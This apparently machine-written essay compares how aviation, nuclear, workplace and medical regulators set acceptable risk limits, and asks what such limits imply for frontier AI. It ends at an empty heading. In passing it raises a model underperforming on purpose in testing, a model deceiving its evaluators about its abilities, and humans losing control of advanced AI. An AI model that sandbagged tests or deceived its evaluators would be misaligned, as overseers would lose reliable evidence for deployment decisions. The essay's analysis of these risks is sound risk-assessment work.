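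Kent stressed that these were bounds and that the true risk could well be zero. He judged a bound by whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was that high. He thought the authorities would never have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not justify running it. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and limits to be agreed well in advance. His own paper mistakenly doubled one of the bounds, an error he corrected in 2015.

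Ord and colleagues add that the main bound took about 30 steps to derive. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the annual bound of 2 in a billion. Such an error would remove the basis for the bound, though it would not itself make the collider dangerous.

The argument had a flaw. Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected bound was less than one in a trillion per year, much lower than the original. The case shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, and that the conclusion can still hold once the flaw is corrected.

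A later safety paper on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN gave three arguments that microscopic black holes made by the collider would not threaten the Earth. First, they would evaporate. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have had noticeable effects. Third, even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the true chance is probably higher.

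That is still far more convincing than the probability below 10^−40 that one of the paper's authors gave in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had already called even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the harm is global, and proposed that a separate team look for flaws in the safety argument. Outside reviewers of AI companies' risk reports can do some of this checking.

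### Safety cases and the doubt inside them

A safety case sets out the reasoning that connects a bound to a deployment decision. Its main claim might be that a particular product has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a certain harm. Narrower claims support the main one, along with evidence and the inferences that connect that evidence to the claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes this assessment of a single system from a company's safety framework, which is a policy for the whole organisation. Developers could use safety cases to decide whether to deploy, and regulators could use them to check compliance.

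Many proposed safety cases end in a yes-or-no claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) object in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers often cannot be certain of such a claim, and so need to assess how much confidence it deserves. The claim may leave out a harm that matters. The evidence may be poor, for instance if a grader missed half the failures. Even when the evidence is accurate, the conclusion drawn from it can be wrong. For example, a model that never completed a cyberattack in testing may have lacked tools that criminals will give it, or it may have performed below its ability.

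Small doubts also add up. If the top claim depends on 20 narrower claims, and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18% if the errors are independent, and could be as high as 20%. By Strigini's arithmetic, that doubt would account for most of the risk unless the developer could show that a failed claim would have limited consequences. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) argues that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that applying everyday techniques more often does not make them rigorous enough.

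*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases from the viewpoint of traditional safety engineering. One published template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, but gives no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. The paper also objects that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on tests just before deployment. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. Without a history of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made.

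This criticism is consistent with the arithmetic. Evidence about how a system was built can reduce the chance that the main claim is wrong, which usually matters more than tightening the claim. Yet the paper's own example still makes an absolute top-level claim that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and knowing that a developer followed a good process does not show how much doubt remains.

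When a reliability claim is in doubt, the best response is sometimes to make a weaker one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its main safety software was originally meant to fail at most once in 10,000 times it was needed, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later tests supported it.

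### What safe operation can add

Bishop and colleagues then ask what an expert can conclude from one limited belief: with confidence 1 − x, the chance of failure per use is at most y. In the worst case, the system fails at rate y if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The chance that the next use fails is then at most

$$y(1-x) + x = x + y - xy.$$

To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 in this way, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The result cannot be lower than the doubt x, however small y is.

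Safe operation lowers the floor, because a system that always fails cannot have worked even once. Conservative Bayesian inference looks for the most pessimistic belief that is consistent with the expert's statement and updates it on n uses without a failure. The worst case is now a system with a failure rate of roughly 1 in n, low enough to have survived so far but high enough to be dangerous. When n is more than a few dozen and y is much smaller than 1/n, the limit is approximately

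$$y + \frac{x}{1-x} \times \frac{1}{2.7\,n}.$$

For an original claim of 0.05% per use, Bishop and colleagues calculate these limits exactly:

| Uses without a failure | Limit with 90% initial confidence | Limit with 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The limit drops quickly but never goes below the original 0.05%, however long the system works, unless the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. If that probability is 50%, 1,000 clean uses lower the limit in the middle column to about 0.019%. An expert might defend such a belief about a short program with a formal proof, but hardly about a large neural network.

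In Strigini's airliner example, about 45,000 flights without a surprise would lower the limit to one in a million. A popular chatbot handles that many messages in seconds, so this method could be very useful for harms common enough to count in messages. However, it assumes that future use will resemble past use and that someone would have noticed every failure, and many chatbot harms happen where the operator can't see them.

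The method is much less useful for catastrophes. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model's chance of causing one is at most one in a million per year. After five years without a catastrophe, the worst-case chance of one in the next year is still about 0.7%, and few companies keep a model in service that long.

The worst-case belief also depends on the question being asked. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing the worst-case belief from one question to answer another makes the result too optimistic. An assessor therefore cannot take the bound for the next use and multiply it to cover a million uses. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities of operating without failure over longer future periods.

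Even the record of past failures may be uncertain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers cases where assessors know how many failures occurred but not which kinds. It proposes calculating the confidence under every possible reading of the record and using the lowest.

*New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) recommends expanding a fleet in steps, which limits the danger while operators collect evidence from a few systems. Suppose a system is claimed to have a negligible failure rate, and there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong. If the next stage of deployment involves as many uses as all the earlier ones together, the worst-case chance of a failure during it is about 2.6%. If it involves only a tenth as many, the chance is about 0.4%. Slower expansion also means giving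 up some of the benefits.

### New versions and continual estimates

A clean record is evidence about the system as it was when the record was made. Partway through the Shuttle programme, a government directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply insulating foam. Benjamin and colleagues report that the change unexpectedly increased the number of debris strikes and raised the risk to the crew by about 80%. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in many more places than a new foam process can change a spacecraft.

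Suppose an AI product's long record supports an upper limit of 1 in 10 million on the chance of harm per use, but there is a 5% chance that an update has introduced a fault that causes harm once in 100 uses. The limit then rises to about 1 in 2,000. The old record is still useful because it can show how often past updates caused trouble. Engineers can also learn from a predecessor, as they did when the Delta rocket replaced unreliable parts of the earlier Thor. Benjamin and colleagues found that Delta started with almost none of Thor's hidden risk. A developer who wanted similar credit for an updated model would need to show which faults the update removed and why it was unlikely to have added others.

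Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating the risk continually instead of treating it as fixed at launch. Their method attributes risk to the system's datasets, hardware and models, none of which has a risk that anyone can observe directly. It starts with a rating for each, then repeats a cycle:

1. Predict how the system and its surroundings will interact.
2. Measure the surprise, meaning the difference between the prediction and what happens.
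3. Infer which component's risk could explain the surprise.
4. Update the estimates and the rules for controlling the system.

If a component's estimated risk gets too high, the method can change how the system uses that component. Banerjee and Raju prove that, under stated assumptions, this keeps risk within a budget and limits false alarms and detection delays. They illustrate the method with an example. They call the division into three components a first approximation that leaves out human oversight, external tools and interactions between AI systems. For an agent that can spend money or change files, those may be the main sources of risk.

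The method would suit gradual changes that leave traces in ordinary behaviour, such as a model's error rate rising as its users change. But surprise is a poor proxy for harm. A system that gives the same bad medical advice every day becomes easy to predict. A new use of a chatbot may also be very surprising but harmless. Records that link past behaviour to its causes can help correct this, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

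## Comparing AI risk with the risks society accepts

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have decided how much risk is acceptable in three ways: by looking at the risks people already run, copying another industry's limits, or weighing costs against benefits. Most have copied another industry's limits, which partly explains why so many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. Agreement between industries is therefore weaker evidence of a considered social judgement than it appears.

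### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from a short calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. According to the European certification guidance *AMJ 25.1309*, new designs should do no worse, which allows one such accident per ten million hours. The engineers then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that would stop it from flying on and landing safely, and gave each an equal share:

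$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}.$$

They admitted that they had chosen the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". They needed a number because without one, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until someone had analysed all its systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different history. In its account, systems caused about four accidents per ten million hours, and the target was set at one per ten million because a safety objective should improve on the past.

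One in a billion is thus the share of the risk budget allotted to each possible failure. The calculation started from an accident rate a thousand times higher. Anyone who compares the total risk from an AI system with one in a billion, on the grounds that air passengers accept no more, is comparing it with only a small part of the risk of flying.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses the probability values that engineers derived for Concorde, because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), these values are not accident-rate targets, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough for approval if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In one of its worked examples, two faults have a combined probability of 5 in 10 billion but still break the rules, because one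 can stay hidden for several flights and the part that then protects the aircraft fails twice as often as the FAA allows.

An AI regulator could adopt aviation's method more easily than its numerical limit, by limiting the total risk and dividing it among the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. But engineers can list an aircraft's critical functions fairly completely, whereas nobody can show that Anthropic's list of eight pathways for misalignment is complete. Dividing all the allowed risk among known pathways leaves none for unknown ones. A single limit on the total at least makes that gap visible. Koessler and colleagues report that American regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

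### Limits on the risk to one person

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses two limits to judge risks in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases, and a risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. People tolerate a risk between the two limits for the sake of its benefits, provided that operators keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

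| | Annual risk of death |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Usual level for "broadly acceptable" | 1 in a million |
| Actual risk, farming and forestry workers, 1999/2000 | 1 in 12,984 |
| Actual risk, construction workers, 1999/2000 | 1 in 21,438 |
| Actual risk, service workers, 1999/2000 | 1 in 388,565 |
| Actual risk to the public from gas, 1994–1999 | 1 in 1.51 million |

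The upper limits are the highest risks the regulator will permit, and actual risks are usually far lower. A developer who argued that an AI product is acceptable because it adds less than 1 in 10,000 to a person's yearly risk of death would be choosing the most lenient figure available.

The upper limit rests on the idea that everyone has a right to some protection, however much other people gain. HSE points out that a rule based only on costs and benefits would set no upper bound on risk. HSE adds that a rule based only on rights tends to push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases. It also says that a rule always demanding the best technology would require furniture makers to install the clean rooms used in medicine factories.

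Public concern about a risk can depend as much on who is at risk and whether someone has been careless as on the probability of harm. The risk from gas was below the broadly acceptable level, yet it still caused concern, partly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks on their tenants' heating. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government required companies that run adventure activities for the young to be licensed, even though few people had died in such activities. People expected very high standards of anyone looking after children.

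In its 1986 policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set goals relative to the risks people already face. A plant's contribution to the risk of death should stay below 0.1% of the existing risk. For people living within a mile, the existing risk is that of dying in other accidents, which then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal is about 5 in 10 million. The goal for cancer deaths is about 2 in a million a year, averaged over everyone within ten miles. A 1983 version used a radius of 50 miles, which is easier to satisfy because it includes more people who live too far away to be in much danger. The commission uses these goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

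The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published an account of nuclear risk after a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, even though some experts thought the public would not understand risk figures or did not want to see them. HSE did so because it found that many people were worried and believed they should have accurate information. The same reasoning supports publishing whatever risk limits AI developers use, especially as the people at risk have had no say in them.

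### Accidents that kill many people at once

An individual limit treats a plant that kills one neighbour in each of 50 separate accidents much like one that kills 50 neighbours together. Many regulators therefore set a second limit for large accidents, using an F-N curve, a graph that shows how often accidents killing N or more people may occur. Both axes are logarithmic, so a rule of the form

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{a}}$$

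is a straight line. C sets its height and a its steepness. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be at least ten times rarer. If a is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which builds in a strong aversion to large disasters.

HSE considers it intolerable for a single major industrial activity to cause an accident killing 50 or more people more often than once in 5,000 years. Extending this criterion to accidents of other sizes requires choosing a slope, a, in the formula C/Nᵃ, which gives the maximum yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people. With a slope of 1, the HSE criterion gives a C of 0.01 and a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents killing 1,000 or more. A Dutch guideline for hazardous installations uses a slope of 2 and a C of 0.001, so its limit for the same accidents is 1 in a billion per year.

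The disagreement extends beyond these two countries, and a developer free to choose among the precedents could justify almost any bound. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million (British, for transporting dangerous substances) to one in 100 billion (Swiss, for tunnels and fixed installations). The British limit for *unacceptable* transport risk was 1 in 10,000, ten times higher than Britain's own 50-death criterion would give if scaled proportionally to 1,000 deaths.

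Regulators also enforce such limits less strictly than the graphs suggest. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances, the policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Operators were supposed to make cheap improvements voluntarily and could make larger ones when old plant reached the end of its life.

### Risks people choose and risks they put up with

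Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to discover what risks society itself accepts, rather than what limits officials have set. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as flying, hunting and using electricity with estimates of their benefits in dollars. He based these estimates on what people spent on an activity if they chose it, and on its contribution to their income if others imposed the risk.

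Starr found that people accepted voluntary risks about a thousand times as high as involuntary ones with the same benefit. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. In principle, one could use these findings to infer an acceptable risk for a new technology from the risks people already accepted.

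But people may accept a technology only because they lack information or alternatives, as van Lier and colleagues point out. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues checked Starr's approach by asking people directly. In their study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk would be acceptable for each.

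The participants generally considered existing risks too high. They saw little relation between an activity's current risk and its benefit, which counts against the idea that society has already struck a sensible balance. The risk they said they would accept, however, did rise with the benefit. Their standards also varied with whether a risk was voluntary, familiar and well understood, and with how likely it was to kill. Because the sample was small and far from representative, the survey is more useful for assessing Starr's method than for setting risk limits.

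Both results matter for AI, but how they apply depends on the harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice has chosen to use it, though they may not know how often it is wrong, so a comparison with other voluntary risks is at least a reasonable start. People have not chosen the risk that criminals will use an AI agent to shut down their hospital, or that a model will help start a pandemic that kills them. Those risks are new, involuntary and poorly understood, so existing limits for familiar dangers are probably too generous.

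### The case for and against risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues ask whether AI should have risk thresholds, given how little anyone can measure the risks. A main argument in favour is that a threshold stated in deaths or damage limits the harm society cares about, while a limit on computing power or model ability may restrict something harmless. Stating risks in the same unit also lets people compare unlike dangers and notice, for example, that a company would accept one expected death a year from cyberattacks but a thousand from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could allow this comparison, but a threshold also ties the estimate to an action. Thresholds also leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, which writing today's methods into law would not.

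However, AI risk estimates are very unreliable. There is little record of past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them. AI also has so many uses that no developer could take responsibility for all the consequences, so a regulator must specify which harms count toward a risk limit. For example, the limit might include harm to victims of AI-assisted attacks but exclude job losses caused by AI. The time period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapons project that takes three years.

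A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of a risk model, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate. This would help, but assessors working separately could again miss causes that the steps share.

The remaining objection is that people do not agree on how to value a life, a future generation or caution. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, and that the judgements matter just as much when they are left unstated. This is their best argument, and it supports stating a limit openly even when no one can yet measure whether a system meets it.

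They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. Neither kind of threshold should settle a decision alone. This makes daily decisions easier but does not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic's range for novel biological weapons ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If society's limit were 1 in 1,000, a capability threshold derived from that range might be far too strict or far too loose, and a precise test of the model's ability would not show which.

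### Limits proposed for AI

The most detailed attempt at a number is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which uses $1 billion of expected harm a year as a reference point for cyberattacks. The figure comes from a Californian law that defines a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The law sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion incident is only $10 million in expected annual harm, while 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each in a year add up to $1 billion without any single incident being catastrophic. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and do not present the figure as a legal limit.

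They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. For each type of attack, they multiply the extra attempts that AI makes possible by the chance of success and the harm per success. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the added harm depends mostly on who can use it:

| How the developer releases the model | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|
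| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same service, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use it | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff can use it | Under $0.01 billion |

Public access would have to fall to an effective 1.5% of its full level to bring the harm down to $1 billion. The estimated harm from public access is fairly robust within the model. It stays above $13 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, and it is still about $18 billion if phishing, fraud and other common attacks are left out entirely.

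The figure for vetted customers has much weaker support. Anterola and colleagues assumed, without measurements, how well vetting would keep out each class of attacker, so their model cannot show that vetting is good enough. They also left out the help that AI gives to defenders. They had two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a company network succeeds: 60% from a practice range and 8.4% from multiplying the probabilities of the attack's steps. They used the higher estimate and described the sevenfold gap as an open question.

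Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold for stricter safeguards that does not depend on the dollar figures. Expected harm only explains why the threshold matters. A model crosses it by completing, even occasionally, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. For biological weapons, they give no number because nobody has observed enough attacks to estimate any of the three factors.

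*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) describes limits mostly in words. A model would be intolerable if it were substantially more useful than the internet and technical manuals for planning a biological attack, or if it could substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. Where a limit calls for a percentage, the paper's examples use letters such as x and y, which governments and other interested parties would replace with numbers.

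Raman and colleagues give more concrete advice on margins. They want developers to set limits well below dangerous capability levels, for instance at half the ability of a human expert when anyone will be able to download the model. They also want some thresholds to ignore safeguards, since users can often get around them. When tests are uncertain, a developer may require the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the average, to lie below the limit. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to precise ones after an accident. In their view, no benefit justifies an intolerable risk, though benefits may count at lower levels of risk. That position is clear, but it depends on the word "substantially", which two evaluators could easily interpret differently.

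A few scientists have offered figures for the acceptable risk of the worst outcomes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested in talks and interviews that the accepted risk of extinction from AI should be on the order of one in 100 million a year, because extinction is so much worse than nuclear meltdowns, whose risk regulators already limit.

The physicist Max Tegmark has asked companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced AI, much as physicists calculated the chance that the first nuclear test, in 1945, would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the nuclear project's leaders, later recalled that he would have refused to go ahead if that chance had been above about three in a million. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90% if companies race to build such an AI. This figure is his estimate of the risk, not a limit on how much risk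 people should accept. Compton's limit was not obviously strict, since with about 2.3 billion people alive it allowed for roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

### An event that kills everyone

If an AI system could cause an event that kills all 8 billion people, the highest acceptable probability of that event would differ greatly between the limits above. The table converts the $1 billion reference using an illustrative value of $10 million per death.

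| Rule applied to extinction | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit of one in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| $1 billion of expected harm | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 |
| Russell's suggestion | 10⁻⁸ | 80 |
| British 50-death criterion, extended in proportion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch curve, extended | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

The individual limit allows the most risk because it applies to each person's risk separately. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies adds only one in a million to each person's yearly risk of death, which the British regulator would usually call broadly acceptable. Expected deaths don't fully capture the problem with this result either. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, over a hundred times the 8,000 expected deaths in the first row, but the rest of humanity survives them.

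The two F-N curves account for the size of the event, but extending them to human extinction is hard to defend. The British criterion concerns an accident that kills 50 people near an industrial site, and extinction would kill 8 billion, or 160 million times as many. Nobody who chose the slope of either line was thinking about extinction, but the difference between a slope of 1 and a slope of 2 accounts for most of the gap of 11 orders of magnitude between the two curves' limits. The number of deaths also stops being a good measure of harm when nobody is left to recover, since a disaster that killed 99% of people would look almost as bad on the graph as extinction.

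No evidence could show that a system met the stricter limits. The main published bound for the Brookhaven particle collider, 2 in a billion per year, would exceed the extended British limit by a factor of about 1,600. The later bound of less than one in a trillion would barely meet the British limit and would be tens of billions of times too high for the Dutch curve. As Ord and colleagues argued, the chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind such figures would be far larger than the figures themselves. A limit of 10⁻²³ in effect bans any activity for which someone can describe a route to extinction, however far-fetched.

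HSE recognises that society may reject some hazards outright because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. Governments could coherently take the same position on some AI systems. But they would have to argue for it directly, because extending a curve only makes the position appear to follow from past practice.

The comparison is still useful for some disputes. If a developer believes there is a 1% chance that its system will cause extinction within ten years, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. That is a thousand times the most lenient limit in the table, so there is no need to choose the right curve. The choice would matter only if the developer could credibly argue that the yearly risk is below one in a million, and the evidence for advanced AI is far too weak for that. A credence of 1% partly reflects ignorance, whereas the old limits were meant for risks that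 engineers could calculate. But making allowances for ignorance would reward developers for collecting little data, the incentive that worried Gasiola and colleagues.

### Consent, fairness and many systems at once

Even a risk that meets the right numerical limit may be wrong to impose. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", which assumes that some authority has the standing to judge that interest. A national regulator can claim that standing for a chemical plant because most of the people in danger live under the government that approved it. An AI system that could endanger everyone imposes a risk on billions of people who cannot vote in its developer's country.

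If imposing a risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, any one person could block the building of a road. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a less demanding condition in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a presumption that people have a right not to have others put them at risk, but he considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most people gain from a system in which everyone may drive under the same rules.

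Advanced AI could satisfy this condition if its benefits spread widely enough, for example through new medicines that help people who have never used a chatbot. But Hansson's condition concerns each person exposed, so a large total benefit is not enough. A farmer without internet access faces the same risk of extinction as a developer's shareholders, but may gain little while they gain much more. The exposure is also not mutual, since the farmer does nothing that puts the developer in comparable danger. On Hansson's view, a company would have to show how people like the farmer benefit, or help create arrangements through which they do. His condition does not specify how large the benefit must be, or how to compare a likely benefit with a small chance of extinction.

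Fairness also depends on who sets the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. They also point out that a rich country might withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic for a poor one. A dollar limit set by a rich country could therefore be too high for poorer countries.

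Most existing risk limits apply to one plant or activity. This works reasonably well when people live near only one or two plants, but everyone on Earth would be exposed to every AI system capable of causing extinction. If 100 such systems each carried an independent yearly risk of one in a million, the combined risk would be about 1 in 10,000 per year and 1% over a century. A fair limit would have to cover all the systems together, and someone would have to divide it among competing companies and countries.

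Limits on marginal risk make this problem worse when the baseline keeps moving. If each new model may be 10% more dangerous than the last, the risk can be almost seven times as high after 20 releases that each met the limit. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, particularly for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw them later. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in including competitors' expected releases in the baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

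A limit on extinction risk also has to be right the first time, because no one would be left to correct it. In other industries, when a limit turns out to be too loose, the survivors can claim compensation, blame the regulator and demand a stricter limit.

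## Risk-benefit analysis where harms and benefits can be counted

Limits on acceptable risk mostly leave out what people gain from a system. When there is enough data on harms and benefits, an analyst can express both in the same unit and see which is larger. Transport planners and makers of medical devices do this routinely, and their methods already cover some AI systems.

### The value of a statistical life

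Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare a safeguard's cost with the deaths it prevents. This value is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, so the value is the $10 million they would pay in total. The US Department of Transportation has used about $13 million in recent years.

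Economists estimate the figure largely from the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous jobs. It is not what anyone would accept for certain death. Richer people can pay more for safety, so applying the method literally would put a higher value on their lives. Governments avoid this by using one figure for everyone in the country, but the problem returns when a system's risks cross borders.

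Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis that each cover 50,000 miles a year and cause one death per 100 million miles. The fleet then causes 0.5 expected deaths a year. An extra sensor would prevent a fifth of them, or 0.1 deaths a year. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, that benefit is worth $1 million a year, so plain cost-benefit analysis favours the sensor if it costs less than $1,000 per car per year. Counting injuries and damage as well would raise that threshold.

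### ALARP and gross disproportion

British safety law demands more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a rock fall, the Court of Appeal ruled that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is the test behind ALARP, the rule that operators must keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE sets no fixed multiplier, but its nuclear inspectors have started from factors of up to 3 for workers and from 2 to 10 for the public, depending on the level of risk. With a factor of 3, the sensor decision changes at the middle price:

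| Sensor's cost per car per year | Cost divided by benefit | Plain cost-benefit analysis | ALARP with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 0.8 | Fit it | Fit it |
| $2,000 | 2 | Leave it out | Fit it |
| $15,000 | 15 | Leave it out | Leave it out |

An economist would object that $2,000 per car comes to $20 million per death prevented, and that the same money might save two lives elsewhere. One reply is that the company pays for the sensor while other people bear the risk. Another is that risk estimates are often too low, as they were for the Space Shuttle, so a margin in favour of safety corrects a known bias.

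ALARP also differs from plain cost-benefit analysis by putting the burden of proof on the operator. The operator must show that a further precaution is not worth taking, and it cannot argue that it lacks the money. But the test covers only whether to add the next safeguard, not whether the taxi service's benefits justify the deaths that remain.

### Medical devices

Device makers do have to answer that question. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets out roughly these steps:

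1. Decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and how to judge the total.
2. Identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
3. Reduce each risk, first through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through warnings and training.
4. If a risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable, accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it. Otherwise change the device, narrow its use or abandon it.
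5. Judge all the remaining risks together against the benefits.
6. Watch how the device performs in use, and revise the analysis.

Benefits here mean better health or better care, so the manufacturer's profits do not count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar judgement before it lets a new kind of device onto the market. Its reviewers weigh the factors listed in its guidance without using a formula. These factors are the size, likelihood and duration of the benefits, the severity and frequency of harms, the uncertainty in both, the alternatives, and how much risk patients would accept. For diagnostic devices, reviewers also consider the harm from false positives and false negatives.

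IDx-DR, which the FDA cleared for sale in 2018, shows why errors in both directions matter. It examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, and decides without a doctor whether the patient needs a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on 819 people, about 24% of whom had more than mild disease. The system caught 87.2% of these cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The table compares it with an invented version tuned to catch 95% and clear 75%.

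| For every 1,000 people screened | Missed cases | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Device as tested, 240 people ill | 31 | 71 |
| More sensitive version, 240 people ill | 12 | 190 |
| Device as tested, 50 people ill | 6 | 88 |
| More sensitive version, 50 people ill | 2 or 3 | 238 |

A patient whose case is missed can lose their sight, while a needless referral means an unnecessary appointment and some worry. Which version is better depends on how many of the clinic's patients are ill. If 240 are ill, the more sensitive version is better when a missed case is at least 6 or 7 times as bad as a needless referral, but if only 50 are ill, a missed case has to be about 38 times as bad.

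The benefit also depends on what would have happened without the device. It finds most of the cases that would have gone undetected in patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination, but using it in place of an excellent specialist could mean missing up to 13% of cases. A cautious assessor would assume more missed cases, because the lower end of the trial's 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was 81.8%, which means 44 missed cases per 1,000 people instead of 31.

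### Safer than a human driver

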